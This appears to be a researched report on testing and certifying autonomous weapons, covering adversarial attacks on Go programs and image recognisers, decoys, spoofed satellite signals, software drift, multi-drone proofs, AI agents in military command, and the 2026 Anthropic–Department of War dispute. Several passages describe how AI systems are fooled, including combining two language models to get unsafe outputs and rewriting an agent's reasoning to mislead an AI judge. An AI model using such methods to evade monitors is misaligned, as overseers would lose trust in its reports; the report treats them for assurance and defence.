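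*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then examined three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from known attacks to its training. The researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns to improve, and they built a program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

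| Program attacked | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on known attacks | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had trained on, and one new adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 search steps won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Training against the attacks also took only an eighteenth of the computation used to find them. But every defended program still lost often to some new adversary, usually one that used a variation on the same ring.

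KataGo's developer explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that KataGo learns by playing against itself, and rings rarely occur in those games. There are an enormous number of ring positions, and what the network learns from ordinary positions does not carry over to them. An adversary needs to find only one that the network misjudges. Weapon testers face the same problem if they fly nearly all their trials over open country and the enemy chooses to fight in villages.

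Later work has not overturned these results. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined two kinds of network and cut the ring attack's chance of success from 70 to 24 per cent. But they measured this on 24 games from the original adversary, and Tseng and colleagues had already shown that an old attack is easier to resist than a new one. KataGo has since moved to a transformer, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, but the last row of the table gives little reason to expect that change alone to remove the weakness. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in the video game Street Fighter, a trained opponent learned to beat programs from every training method tested. People could also beat these programs fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

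Some differences between Go and war make attacks easier in Go, and others make them harder. The Go adversary could practise against an exact copy of its victim for as long as it liked, and its moves were always carried out exactly. A military opponent may have no copy, and paint meant to fool a camera fades. But a Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, while the ways to arrange a scene in front of a camera are practically unlimited. The experiments can't supply a failure rate for any weapon, but they do refute the inference that a system with excellent average performance is safe against an opponent.

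### Certificates for altered images

A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change within stated limits can alter a network's answer. It therefore covers attacks nobody has invented yet, as *PatchDEMUX* (2025) emphasises.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed randomized smoothing, the best-known method for large images, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The computer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If an opponent changes the image only slightly, its noisy copies look much like those of the original, so the most common answer stays the same.

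Let σ be the strength of the noise, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Let *p*₁ be the probability of the most common answer and *p*₂ that of the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the total change to the image is less than

*R* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)].

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the brightness values. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, *R* is about 1.16. The computer estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. By the rule of three, 300 noisy copies that all produce "tank" support a *p*₁ of 0.99 at 95 per cent confidence.

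A radius of 1.16 is very small. Turning a ten-by-ten patch of pixels from black to white changes 300 values by 1 each, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The total change is √300, or about 17, which is fifteen times the radius. Even turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.7, which exceeds the radius. If the permitted change is spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, each value can change by 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. To certify the ten-by-ten patch with the same probabilities, the noise would have to be about 7.4, more than seven times the difference between black and white, and no network could recognise a tank through that much noise.

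Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers at a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Some other methods are still limited to small pictures. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses three collections whose largest images are 64 by 64 pixels. A camera image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 244 times as many pixels.

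Certificates designed for patches cover much larger attacks. They hold against any change within one small region. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a leading method, PatchCleanser, which masks parts of the image so that at least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever it is. A second mask helps determine whether the answer under the first can be trusted. If the network is right under every combination of two masks, no patch of that size can change the final answer. PatchCleanser certified 62.1 per cent of ImageNet photographs against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image, ten times the area of a ten-by-ten-pixel patch on a 224-by-224-pixel image.

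Newer work certifies more images but not much larger patches. *CertMask* (2025) tests patches covering up to 3 per cent of the image. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) raised the share of traffic-sign images certified against a 2.4 per cent patch from 1.7 to 53.5 per cent for one network and from 4.8 to 60 per cent for another. Each image took 666 passes through the network, so keeping up with a camera that produces 30 images a second would take almost 20,000 passes a second.

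The sheets in Woo and Lee's experiment would be too large for a patch certificate to cover if the detector were given a close-up of each car. A sheet measured about one square metre, and a car seen from above measures perhaps eight, so the sheet would fill roughly 12 per cent of the close-up. Camouflage netting can cover even more, up to the entire vehicle.

A certificate also does not show that an answer is right. If the network classifies a bus as a tank, a certificate for that image would prove only that small changes to the image cannot correct the error. The published percentages count correct answers on labelled test images, but images seen during a mission have no labels. The usual patch certificate also starts from a clean image, while the drone may only ever see the patched one. *MRCert* (2026) addresses how to certify images that may already contain a patch.

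### Physical limits and independent sensors

Real opponents cannot do everything that a mathematical one can. They have to print the pattern and put it on a vehicle, and it may not work in every light or from every angle. Woo and Lee's patterns on the ground lost much of their effect outdoors, which supports this reply, but their roof patterns mostly did not. Physical limits can support a guarantee only if somebody specifies them, for instance as a maximum number of decoys or a maximum patch size, and has good evidence that the opponent cannot exceed them. The United States requires tests against adaptive adversaries, as the discussion of certification explains, but a test team's failure to find a trick does not show that none exists.

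Adding a different kind of sensor makes deception more expensive. A thermal camera could tell a cold inflatable tank from a real tank with its engine running. But as with two recognition programs that vote, engineers can multiply the two sensors' error rates to get the chance that both are wrong only if the errors are independent. An opponent who puts a heater in the inflatable tank can fool both sensors at once. The second sensor still rules out the cheapest decoys, which may be most of them.

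For position, an independent sensor can support a worst-case bound. Motion sensors inside the drone receive no outside signal, so a false satellite signal cannot affect them. If the drone starts from a known position and the monitor always relies on the motion sensors alone, the boundary holds whatever signals the opponent sends. However, the sensors' error keeps growing, so the usable area shrinks over time. With the drift assumed earlier, about 73 per cent of the ten-kilometre square is usable after ten minutes, and eventually none of it is.

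### Fuel, counters and holding fire

Some limits need no outside information, so they hold against any opponent who cannot physically tamper with the weapon, or with its software before launch. An opponent cannot add fuel to a munition in flight, or make a counter record three releases when there have been four. A timer is equally hard to manipulate if it has its own clock, but easier if it takes the time from a satellite signal.

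They can also use other means to limit what an opponent achieves. One example is the earlier bound of sixty injured civilians, which combined the number of munitions with a limit on how many people could be near any landing point. Decoys don't change this figure, because it already allows for the worst choice of landing points, but an opponent who draws a crowd into the area does. The bound is also loose, because the weapon could injure sixty civilians, which would be a catastrophe, without violating its guarantees.

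The remaining option is to hold fire when in doubt. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) offers a certificate that suits this rule. It guarantees that a patch cannot cause a wrong answer without a warning, and a drone could treat every warning as an order not to attack. This guarantee is easier to achieve than one that the network will recover the right answer from a patched image. For patches covering about 2 per cent of the image, the share of images both correctly classified and certified was only 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points below the network's normal accuracy.

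An opponent who learns of the rule can exploit it. If a printed sheet on the roof reliably triggers the warning, an army can put one on each of its tanks, and the drone will stay within every bound but return without firing. Its owner will then be tempted to ignore warnings, at least when the object looks very much like a tank, and the drone could then attack convincing decoys.

How much this matters depends on what happens when the weapon holds fire. A drone searching the countryside usually loses one mission, and people can look at the pictures and decide what to do next. A warship's crew doesn't have time to do that when a missile is incoming. If an opponent can make the missile look doubtful enough that the close-in gun holds fire, the crew may have to accept a higher risk of false attacks and keep other aircraft well away.

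## Weapons that change or act in groups after testing

An army whose drone keeps attacking inflatable tanks will want to retrain its recognition software. The new version may resist the trick, but it is a different program, so the old version's clean trials do not establish the new one's error rate. Suppose the old version mistook muddy buses for tanks, and the new one gets those right but mistakes buses with roof racks for tanks. If the two kinds of bus are equally common, both versions have the same overall error rate, but a commander who has learned to keep the drone away from muddy roads will no longer prevent its mistakes by doing so.

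### Changes to the software and its memory

Engineers can recover some evidence without flying new trials by replaying recordings of the old ones through the new network. This evidence is weak if the developers also used those recordings for retraining, because the network may have memorised the answers. The recordings also contain only what the old version flew past, and a drone that makes different decisions will fly a different route and meet different objects.

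Evidence about the parts that stayed the same can remain valid. Retraining the recognition software does not affect the proof that the drone releases at most four munitions, but updating the operating system might, because the operating system protects the release routine's counter.

Changing a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, means replacing all of it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this for Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic cannot update a Claude model as it would conventional software, and has to train a complete replacement. Cloud companies and the US Department of War (the Department of Defense's new name) repeat their testing for each new model before it enters military use.

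A weapon that learns in the field changes without anyone issuing a new version. Suppose the drone's software makes its sensor slightly less strict after every flight that ends without an attack, and each adjustment multiplies the rate of mistakes on false targets by 1.1. Ten such flights raise that rate from 1.3 to 3.3 per cent. In an area with 25 false targets and no real one, the chance of a false attack rises from 0.27 to 0.56. The drone would also recognise more tanks, so its users might think it was improving.

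Stored memory can change a weapon's behaviour even if its code and weights stay the same. In the earlier notation, *f*(*e*) becomes *f*(*e*, *h*), where *h* is everything the weapon has stored. Testers usually start from an empty or standard memory *h*₀, and their results apply to *f*(*e*, *h*₀). If the drone once recorded a parked bus as a tank, it may treat the next bus in the same place with less caution.

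*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group. When one officer relieves another, the new officer inherits the system's earlier inferences along with its observations, and cannot tell the two apart. Current practice does not prompt a retest, because the system's version number has not changed.

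### Freezing, retesting and expiry dates

The simplest remedy is to freeze the weapon by allowing no updates or learning and wiping its memory before each flight, so *h* is always *h*₀. The test results still describe the weapon, but the places where it flies keep changing as opponents invent new decoys and civilians buy new vehicles. Wiping the memory also erases useful information, such as the position of a hospital that the drone found on its last flight.

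Retesting a weapon after every change takes time. At twenty trials a day, a series of 3,000 takes 150 days. If the developers release an update every month, the army will still be testing the first one when the fifth arrives. The army can retest less if it has a reliable rule for deciding which evidence a change affects. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing from American regulation of medical devices, in which the regulator approves a limited range of future changes in advance. For a radar-seeking munition, a plan approved this way might let engineers add hostile radars to the signal library within frequency ranges they have already checked for civilian signals, but require a full retest for any change to the release software.

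Test evidence can go out of date even if the weapon stays the same, because the world around it changes. Freezing the weapon or retesting it after changes doesn't address this, but an expiry date does, if somebody can estimate how quickly the evidence ages. Suppose tests support a limit of one mistake per 1,000 civilian vehicles and the authority will accept two per 1,000. Each month, unfamiliar new models replace at most two in every 10,000 vehicles on the roads. In the worst case, the software mistakes every one of them for a tank, which adds 0.02 percentage points a month to the limit. The limit rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent in five months, so the evidence should expire then. The replacement rate has to come from traffic records, and an opponent's new decoy could make the evidence out of date overnight.

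Monitoring can reveal some changes before the expiry date. Engineers can keep a frozen copy of the weapon's software from the time of testing and feed it a sample of the sensor data that the weapon records in service. If the copy and the weapon give different answers, learning or memory has altered the weapon. If they agree, they may still both be wrong, for example about a new model of bus. Richard and colleagues warn that a monitor that compares a system only with its own recent behaviour can miss slow deterioration, because the deterioration becomes part of the baseline. They recommend keeping a fixed reference as well. They do not say how large a change should trigger a retest, and call this a primary unresolved issue.

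### Two drones and one permitted attack

Testing each weapon separately may also reveal little about what several weapons will do together. Suppose a commander sends two drones into a valley to destroy a rocket launcher and wants at most one attack between them. Each drone's release routine limits it to one attack, and engineers have proved both routines correct. If the drones make *a* and *b* attacks, the proofs establish that *a* ≤ 1 and *b* ≤ 1, which implies only that *a* + *b* ≤ 2. Both drones can therefore attack without breaking their own limits.

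The designers might have each drone send a radio message when it attacks, so that the other holds fire. This fails if the message takes a second to arrive and both drones attack within that second. A better design uses a single electronic permit. A drone may attack only while it holds the permit, and attacking uses the permit up. To hand it over, a drone deletes its copy before sending the permit to the other. The number of permits, including any in transit, is one at launch. A handover doesn't change that number and an attack reduces it to zero, so the pair can make at most one attack.

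Proofs like this use assume-guarantee reasoning. For each part *M* of a system, engineers prove a statement of the form

⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩,

which means that *M* keeps its guarantee *G* as long as everything around it has so far kept to the assumption *A*. Here the guarantee is that the drone follows the permit rules. The assumption is that the other drone follows them too and that the radio never delivers the same permit twice.

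Each drone's proof assumes that the other drone follows the rules, but the reasoning is not circular. If either drone ever broke a rule, there would have to be a first violation. Until then the other drone had followed the rules, so the assumption held, and the proof for the drone that broke the rule shows that it could not have done so. A first violation is therefore impossible, so neither drone ever breaks a rule.

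The argument works for safety properties, because any violation happens at a definite moment, but not for liveness properties. If each of two drones is guaranteed to return to base once the other has returned, both guarantees hold even if neither drone ever returns.

### When assumptions about the other parts fail

The radio is the weakest part of the permit design. If it loses the permit, neither drone can attack, which is safe but leaves the rocket launcher intact. The designers may therefore let the commander issue a new permit after a minute of radio silence. If the original was only delayed, the drones then have two permits and can make two attacks.

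An update to one drone can also invalidate the proof about the other. Suppose the manufacturer changes the second drone's software so that it backs up its data and restores it after a restart. If the drone hands over the permit and then restarts, it has the permit again. The proof about the first drone no longer holds, even though that drone hasn't changed, because it relied on how the second drone behaved before the update.

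Limits that hold whatever the other drones do become very loose in a swarm. Fifty drones with four munitions each can release 200. With at most fifteen civilians near any landing point, the earlier bound of sixty injuries rises to 3,000. If each drone has a one in 1,000 chance of making a single false attack on a mission, the chance that at least one drone does so can be as high as 5 per cent. Drones with identical software may instead all err together. The chance of any false attack then stays at one in 1,000, but if it happens, all fifty drones make one. The average number of false attacks is the same in both cases, but drones that err together could kill many people at once.

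Crowding can break an assumption for many weapons at once. Suppose engineers have proved that each drone can turn back at the boundary as long as no other drone is within 100 metres, and have tested this with three drones. If wind pushes thirty drones towards the same edge, most of them may be within 100 metres of another when they have to turn back, and the proof would not cover them.

An army has no guarantees about how an opponent's autonomous weapons will behave. Suppose two hostile armies each patrol a border with drones that fly at 50 metres a second. Each drone turns towards any unknown aircraft to identify it, and treats the aircraft as an attacker if the gap closes at more than 80 metres a second. Both armies have tested their drones against aircraft flying across their path, where the gap closes at about 50. When the two drones meet, each turns towards the other, the gap closes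 at 100, and both open fire, although neither has malfunctioned. Designers who thought of this case could subtract the drone's own speed from the closing speed, but they cannot test every response of software they have never seen and the other army may change next week.

They can still use the worst-case approach from the aircraft collision proofs, which does not depend on the opponent's software. The resulting bound may be much stricter than it would need to be if the two sides cooperated, and it gives no information about how the opponent's weapon will respond.

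### AI agents in military command

Richard and colleagues studied a related problem in command systems, which help officers plan and coordinate operations but do not strike anything themselves. The systems they studied use AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that pursue a goal over many steps, use other software and remember earlier work. In June 2026 the Department of War launched one such project, Agent Network, to scan intelligence and present commanders with options, and promised rigorous testing.

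Richard and colleagues collected 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They identified eight assumptions behind the practices and argued that agents weaken all of them.

| Assumption | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can specify the relevant behaviour and divide it into classes | Agents work out new actions as they go |
| Testers can specify the inputs | Agents choose which sources to consult |
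| The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | Agents can start using new ones after deployment |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Small differences build up from one step to the next |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Memory changes without any declaration |
| The objective stays fixed | Agents may reorder their priorities |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents act on messages that other agents compose during operation |
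| A human can supervise the system | Agents may be too fast and too opaque to follow |

The first assumption matters because testers cannot test every action, so they pick one example from each class of similar actions. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes two unit transfers. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both in the class "unit transfers" and might examine only the first.

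Assume-guarantee reasoning relies on an assumption about how parts combine into a whole. For conventional programs, engineers write down in advance what each program may send to the other. Agents often exchange ordinary sentences, so there may be no precise assumption to put in the proof. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which an attacker who combined two language models obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for attacks on either model alone. The experiment concerned deliberate misuse, but it refutes the idea that two parts that pass their safety tests must form a safe whole.

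The argument about the eight assumptions is mostly an inference from how agents work and what the test methods require. Richard and colleagues did not run the tests on agents and watch them fail, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already deal with some of the gaps. They conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim that such a system is safe to use, but think four narrower claims recoverable if the methods mature:

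- The agent is fit for one stated role under stated conditions. Makers of self-driving cars make similar claims about particular roads and weather, though a battlefield is harder to describe in advance.
- Testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable.
- A separate program checks the most consequential actions against written rules before the agent carries them out.
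- Testers know how much the results vary when they repeat the same task.

The second claim is the most fragile because somebody has to judge long records of the agent's steps. A second language model can do this cheaply, but Richard and colleagues found in an experiment that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They would use these judges to explore and sort records, not to certify a system.

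How much of this applies to a weapon depends on its design. A radar-seeking munition with a fixed signal library and no memory between flights satisfies most of the eight assumptions, while a swarm that shares a map and divides up its own tasks satisfies far fewer. The first and third of the narrower claims correspond closely to operating conditions and runtime monitors. These are easier to specify for a drone than for a planning system because position and speed are physical quantities.

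Command agents also affect simple weapons by giving them orders. A drone's monitor enforces whatever boundary it receives. If an agent confuses two villages and sends the wrong coordinates, the drone will stay inside the wrong area. Every proof about the drone will still be correct, because the proofs assume that the mission data are right. Someone therefore has to check the data separately.

### The dispute over language models in weapons

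In early 2026, the Department of War wanted a contract that allowed it to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, one of them for fully autonomous weapons. (The other was mass surveillance of Americans.)

In February, Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on making these systems more reliable, and that the Department had not accepted. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he said AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that remains technically unsolved.

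The Department's officials mostly talked about who should decide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose, in a post reproduced by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. AP's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* reports that the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". According to CBS News, the Department's position was that internal policies already restricted such weapons and the contract did not need to.

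Emil Michael, the Department's chief technology officer, argued for more autonomy. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he says the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. His two examples of low risk are intercepting a hypersonic missile in space with 90 seconds to respond and using a laser to shoot down drones over a base while the soldiers sleep. These examples fit Parnell's statement only if switching the system on counts as human involvement.

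Michael's examples are good ones, because both places should contain few civilian false targets. But missiles can carry decoys, and the Patriot shootdowns happened when friendly aircraft were flying where missiles were expected. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic had been willing to make exceptions for cases like these, and that he could not foresee every exception the military would need. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

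Neither Amodei's statement nor Michael's examples include an error rate, so they do not show how reliable a language model would be at any particular task. Measuring an error rate would take more trials than usual because language models can give different answers to the same input. If a model mistakes the bus in a particular picture for a tank on one run in 200, a tester who shows it the picture once will almost certainly miss the problem.

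Amodei's objection is serious for target bounds. But containment bounds could still hold if a language model flew the vehicle-hunting drone, because the release routine and the boundary monitor do not depend on how the model chooses its actions.

In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, relying on a memo in which Michael warned that Claude's behaviour could "drift" and that Anthropic might alter the model during operations. In August the district court found that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, and it ruled for Anthropic on most claims. In September an appeals court upheld a separate exclusion under a different law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Department cannot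 rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

The two courts' views on the technical point are compatible, because the district court described a frozen version and the appeals court was concerned with later versions. An army that wants the stability of a frozen version and the improvements of later ones has to test each later version again.

Changing suppliers creates the same work. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Department was preparing to switch its classified AI work from Anthropic's Claude to other companies' models. The government had conceded in the district court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The Department would need new evidence for the replacements, whatever it had learned from testing Claude.

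## Certification and the decision to field a weapon

Evidence about a weapon comes in very different forms. For the vehicle-hunting drone, it might include a proof about the release routine, a record of 300 test flights and a scout's report on last night's traffic. The authority that approves or refuses the drone has to judge what this evidence shows as a whole. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries use an assurance case for this purpose, which sets out their claims, the evidence for each one, and the argument linking the evidence to the claims.

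### A short assurance case

Suppose a commander wants the drone to search twenty square kilometres for enemy tanks between two and three in the morning, during a curfew. The drone carries four munitions, and the crew has set the release routine to allow only one release. The case for the mission could rest on six claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The drone releases at most one munition | A machine-checked proof about the release routine | Proof |
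| 2. The munition lands inside the area | A monitor blocks releases within 350 metres of the edge; trials support the figures for navigation error and drift | Monitor and tests |
| 3. It lands before three o'clock | A separate clock blocks releases after 2:59, and the fall takes less than a minute | Monitor |
| 4. The sensor mistakes at most one civilian vehicle in 100 for a tank | 300 passes over civilian vehicles at night without a mistake | Tests |
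| 5. At most five civilian vehicles are in the area | The curfew and scouts' reports | Intelligence |
| 6. At most fifteen civilians are within 50 metres of any point where the munition could land | Maps and scouts' reports | Intelligence |

The first three claims imply that the drone will strike at most once, and only inside the area and before three o'clock. Claims 4 and 5 imply that the chance of a false attack is at most 5 per cent, provided the drone passes each vehicle only once. Claims 1 and 6 imply that the strike will injure at most fifteen civilians, provided the munition cannot harm anyone more than 50 metres away.

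A reviewer must look for gaps in the case. Nothing in the table rules out friendly tanks, so the case needs a seventh claim that does, also based on intelligence. Claim 2 fails if an opponent sends false satellite signals. Claim 4 assumes that the 300 test vehicles resembled the vehicles on these roads, and that nobody has altered the vehicles on these roads to look like tanks.

People who assess a system they already believe is safe may not look hard for hazards. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its writers had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved.

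An assurance case can also show where more evidence would help most. Suppose an official is 95 per cent sure of claim 4 and 90 per cent sure of claim 5. The chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15 per cent. If the official assumes that a false attack would then be certain, the overall chance of one is up to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 19 per cent. Thousands more test flights could remove nearly all the doubt about the sensor, but the doubt about the traffic would still keep the figure above 10 per cent. Another scout would cost less and reduce the figure more.

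Claims 1 to 4 are mostly about the drone, so an authority can judge them months ahead, but nobody can judge claims 5 and 6 until the night of the mission. The authority can therefore certify the drone only on a condition, such as "for use where the commander has good grounds to expect no more than five civilian vehicles", and the commander has to supply the rest of the case.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

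The American rules for approving such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing that provides "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures. In notes published by CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre points out that the older version used "ensure", a stricter word. The newer wording is more accurate because no finite series of tests can ensure anything about what an opponent will try next, but it does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

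The directive's definition of failure includes failures caused by decoys, jamming and false signals, so a drone that attacks an inflatable tank has failed even if its software ran exactly as written. Officials must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive gives no number for "acceptable", although it makes an under secretary responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

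It is more specific about containment, where a weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, than about targets. The weapon's design and planned use must together account for the risks to objects that are not targets, consistent with the commander's intent. The under secretary also oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all parts of a weapon that do not use AI. For AI, the requirements concern implementing the department's ethical principles, one of which is reliability, so the recognition software, the hardest part to guarantee, has the vaguest standard.

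Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. At the second review, the officials must confirm that testers assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that someone will monitor it for changes in its data, use and surroundings. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

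Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, if their targets are objects
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects
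- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The vehicle-hunting drone needs a review if its crew tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, but it may count as semi-autonomous, and so be exempt, if the crew has selected a particular formation of tanks. The directive also counts some homing missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's procedures maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in view. Because this exemption depends on the crew's tactics, inspecting the missile alone could not show whether it applies.

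The exemption for defensive weapons is reasonable when a ship's crew has only seconds to react. But a Patriot battery defending a base would probably qualify too, and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The directive doesn't apply to mines at all.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole, and quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. DefenseScoop (2023) spent months asking the Pentagon how it was carrying out the updated process, and found it reluctant to discuss individual reviews. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials have rejected dangerous weapons or have hardly reviewed any.

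### A directive under revision

The 2023 text may no longer be in force in December 2026. On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum requiring the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Pentagon may have missed the 3 September deadline, replaced the text, or changed it without publicity.

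Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the hurry in a letter to the defense secretary, asking what would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding or shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop reports that he also warned that an opponent might deliberately trigger an accident with a hastily fielded weapon to get the host country to close its bases to American forces. Such an opponent would look for ways to cause false attacks, the failures that matter most for a target bound.

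An update could also change what the rules cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. An assurance case for a drone would be incomplete if a program on a distant server chose its targets, so CSIS's proposal would direct the review at the software, where more of the risk is.

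The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law and set criteria for testing. The draft relies on the Pentagon's test office, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record could give engineers more data for their statistics, because near misses are usually more common than accidents. For example, if a drone has locked on to a bus and then broken off twenty times, engineers can study those cases before anyone is hurt.

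### Numerical targets in civil aviation

Civil aviation regulators put numbers on acceptable risk. Under the American and European rules for large airliners, a system failure that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is about one in ten million for a hazardous failure, which could kill or seriously injure a few people on board, and about one in 100,000 for a major failure, which mainly adds to the crew's work or reduces safety margins.

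The first figure came from accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. For new designs to do no worse, all their systems together could cause at most one such accident per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner might have a hundred possible system failures that could each cause a serious accident, so they limited each to one occurrence per billion flight hours.

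A military authority could reason in the same way. Suppose it will accept one false attack a year from a fleet that flies 2,000 missions, and the assurance case identifies five independent ways for such an attack to happen. Each may then occur on at most one mission in 10,000. Demonstrating that rate for even one of them would take about 30,000 trials without a false attack, so the authority would know that live tests alone could not show that the fleet meets its target.

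Aviation's numerical safety targets do not solve the problem of recognition software, because regulators don't apply them to software directly. They accept that nobody can calculate the probability of a design error in a program. The usual standard, DO-178C, instead requires stricter development and checking when an error would have worse consequences. It was written for programs whose requirements people can state in full, and nobody can do that for "recognise a tank".

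The numbers also depend on how engineers classify a failure. On the Boeing 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could cause a program called MCAS to push the nose down. Boeing did not rate an unwanted activation as catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct it. Two crews could not correct it, and 346 people died in the crashes of 2018 and 2019. A weapon's assurance case would have a similar weakness if it assumed that a supervisor would always stop a mistaken attack.

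The Pentagon's directive refers to a military safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which ranks hazards by severity and probability. The standard requires more senior officials to accept more serious risks, whereas the aviation rules also set a level of risk above which the regulator should refuse a design.

### Legal reviews under Article 36

A weapon can meet every technical requirement and still be unlawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting people in war, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy.

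Legal reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. They consider its normal, expected use and need not foresee every misuse. This is fairly simple for a rifle because the soldier decides later what to shoot at. An autonomous weapon makes part of that decision itself, so reviewers need to know how well it does so. A 1 per cent error rate for a drone is of little use unless they know whether it means 1 per cent of vehicles, attacks or missions, and in what kind of place.

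Conditional approval is often the sensible result, as in the assurance case. Reviewers might find the drone lawful in open country under a curfew but unlawful over a busy town. The conditions protect civilians only if the commander receives them in a usable form, such as a maximum number of civilian vehicles.

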